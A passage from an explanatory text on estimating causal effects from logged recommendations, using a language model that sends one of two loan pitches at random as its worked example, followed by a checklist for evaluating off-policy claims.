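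Their running example is a language model that writes two pitches for a loan and sends one at random. Suppose half of 1,000 readers are generous, but nobody records which ones. Generous readers fund 60% of plain pitches and 70% of concrete ones. The others fund 20% of plain pitches and 30% of concrete ones. The model writes two concrete pitches for 300 of the generous readers, two plain ones for 300 of the others, and one of each for the remaining 400, half of whom are generous.

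Overall, readers fund 62% of the concrete pitches they see and 28% of the plain ones, a difference of 34 percentage points. Now keep only the 400 readers with one pitch of each kind. A coin toss decided which pitch they saw, so generosity is balanced between the two groups. They fund 50% of concrete pitches and 40% of plain ones, and the difference is the correct 10 points. In symbols, with V for the feature of the pitch shown and V′ for that of the pitch not shown,

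effect = E[R | V = 1, V′ = 0] − E[R | V = 0, V′ = 1].

If the two pitches weren't equally likely, the analyst weights each record by the inverse of the shown pitch's probability within the pair. If the unshown pitch was ρ times as likely as the shown one, that probability is 1/(1 + ρ) and the weight is 1 + ρ.

The log also allows an outcome check like the one above. A pitch that nobody saw can't affect funding, but among readers who saw a concrete pitch, 70% fund the loan if the unseen pitch was also concrete and 50% if it was plain. This gap shows that the model matched its pitches to its readers, so a comparison based only on the pitches they saw would be confounded.

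Athey and colleagues call their quantity the *conditional treatment-averaged causal effect*. It averages over users and the pairs of items the algorithm produced for them, using only pairs that differ in the feature. If the analyst kept the other 600 readers and counted their effect as zero, the estimate would fall from 10 points to 4.

This estimate includes the effects of other features that usually change with the one being studied. For example, concrete pitches might also contain more stories. If concreteness adds 3 points and the stories add 7, the method gives 10. That correctly predicts what would happen if the system always sent the more concrete of its two pitches, but rewriting a pitch to be more concrete without adding a story would gain only 3. To separate the two effects, the analyst needs pairs that differ in concreteness but not in storytelling, and some algorithms never produce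 them.

For a language model, the developer can generate a second response and record the log-probabilities of both, which doubles the computation needed for generation. If the model's probabilities aren't available, the analyst can rerun the same prompt many times and count how often the feature appears. If 70% of the reruns for a group of prompts are friendly, about 70% of the responses that users originally saw should have been friendly. A mismatch suggests that the model or its settings have changed. The method also fails if the unshown item is a fixed runner-up that the system would never have displayed.

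### A checklist for judging another team's claim

1. **What is the claim?** Ask for the exact policy, outcome, population and period.
2. **Who chose the logged actions, and what did they know?** If they used information that the file lacks, ask how strong its influence would have to be to overturn the result.
3. **Did the old policy sometimes take every action the new one would take, in each kind of case?** If not, ask for a range or for the assumption that fills the gap.
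4. **Did the system log the propensities?** If the team estimated them, trust plain weighting and the effective sample size less.
5. **What do the weights look like?** Ask for their average within important groups, the effective sample size and the share that the largest weights carry.
6. **Which estimators did the team try?** Ask for every result, including the ones left out of the presentation.
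7. **Did the same records help to choose the policy?** If so, ask for its score on records that played no part in the choice.
8. **How does the interval compare with the present policy's value?** Steier reads a narrow interval above that value as a sign that deployment is safe, and a wide one as a sign that the data can't support a confident claim. Neither reading allows for hidden confounding.
9. **Did earlier results affect which data the system collected, or could people respond to the new policy?** Ordinary intervals may be wrong in the first case, and old records may mislead in the second.
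10. **Has the method passed a test it could have failed?** Look for a correct prediction of a past policy change, a zero effect on an outcome the action can't influence, or a small live trial. Without one, the claim may justify a trial but not a full launch.
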